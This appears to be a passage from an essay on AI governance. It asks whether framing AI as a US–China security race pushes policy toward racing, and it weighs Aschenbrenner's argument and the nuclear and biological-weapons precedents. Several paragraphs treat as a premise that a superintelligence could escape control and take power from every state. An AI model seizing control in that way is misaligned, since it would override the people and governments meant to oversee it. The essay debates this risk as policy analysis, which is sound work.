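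Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay is more relevant because he took the danger of misaligned AI seriously and still wanted to race. He argued that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it to get safety right, then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan depends on China not starting a preventive war while America pulls ahead, and on American leaders caring about safety once they have won. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

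Aschenbrenner shows that a person can fear losing control of AI and still favour racing if they trust their own country to be more careful than its rival. An advocate who wants restraint must therefore persuade governments that nobody, including them, could yet control a superintelligence. As in the two-state game, a leader who thinks control is likely will still think the race is worth winning.

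AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* goes further and argues that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete for it. If that is right, warning governments about mass death has the same fault as warning them about sovereignty, because a machine that could defeat every army is a very attractive weapon to a listener who expects to control it. Werner points out that China hears these claims too and might decide to catch up or to stop American development by force.

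Some evidence suggests that security language has not shifted policy toward racing. Andy Burnham's Manchester Compact and the leaders' call of September 2026 both stress human control and seek shared rules, though most of the leaders who signed the call have no frontier developer to restrain.

### The bomb and biological weapons

The usual warning about racing comes from the history of atomic weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. For a few years after 1945, governments seriously discussed giving control of dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The American proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed amid Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

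Matthew Rendall writes in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* that people in 1945 did not agree on how dangerous nuclear weapons were. Harry Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb required extraordinary measures, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognised the danger, societies had organised themselves around nuclear weapons, and giving them up had become difficult.

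Concern for state security later led to arms control as well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and both gained from keeping the bomb away from other countries. Their leaders still cared about national security, but they could no longer expect to win a nuclear war. The treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons but left the superpowers' arsenals in place.

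Security reasoning can also lead a government to give up a weapon. In November 1969, after a National Security Council review, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers saw little military use for germs, which act slowly, spread unpredictably and can infect the side that releases them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it did not want to show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A treaty banning biological weapons followed in 1972, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

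The two cases differed mostly in how useful the weapons were to their owners. Leaders thought the bomb was extremely useful and had nothing to replace it with, but they had better weapons than germs, which they thought were unreliable. Under the sovereignty argument, superintelligence is in effect like a germ weapon, because it would harm whoever released it. A country could renounce superintelligence and keep ordinary AI, much as Nixon gave up germ weapons but kept his missiles.

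The comparison fails in two ways. Soviet cheating did not leave the United States defenceless, whereas a rival that secretly built a superintelligence and managed to control it might. Nixon also knew which laboratories to close, but nobody knows exactly where the line between useful and uncontrollable AI systems lies. Rendall quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's image of companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one before, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone.

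### What the record can establish about cause

Companies and politicians have used fear of China to argue against safety rules, and at least once, in May 2026, Trump gave it as his reason for delaying one. I think this fear probably did contribute to the delay. It is much harder to show that it caused the wider shift in American policy towards faster AI development, because Trump already opposed Biden's rules when he took office, and his advisers had close ties to technology investors who shared that view.

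Biden and Trump both wanted to stay ahead of China but chose different policies, which also suggests that talk of a race does not determine policy. Biden restricted chip exports and asked companies to let the government test their models. Trump removed many of Biden's measures and allowed some advanced chips to be sold to China, then adopted voluntary testing after new models alarmed his officials. The differences seem to come from who was advising the president, what those advisers believed about AGI, and what the latest models could do. Talk of a race probably made the permissive choices easier to defend.

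Officials' own papers would be better evidence if they showed someone dropping a safety measure after hearing about China and for no other apparent reason. Researchers could also compare similar bills across several American states, including some where lobbyists raised China and some where they didn't. But lobbyists may raise China most often where a bill is already likely to pass, which would make the argument look less effective than it is.

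No major power has based its policy on the idea that a superintelligence would take control from every state, so there is almost no outcome to measure for the narrower claim about AI itself. The few who have argued from loss of control have recommended different policies. Aschenbrenner wanted to race, Gladstone AI wanted licences and export controls, and Des Browne wants a ban.
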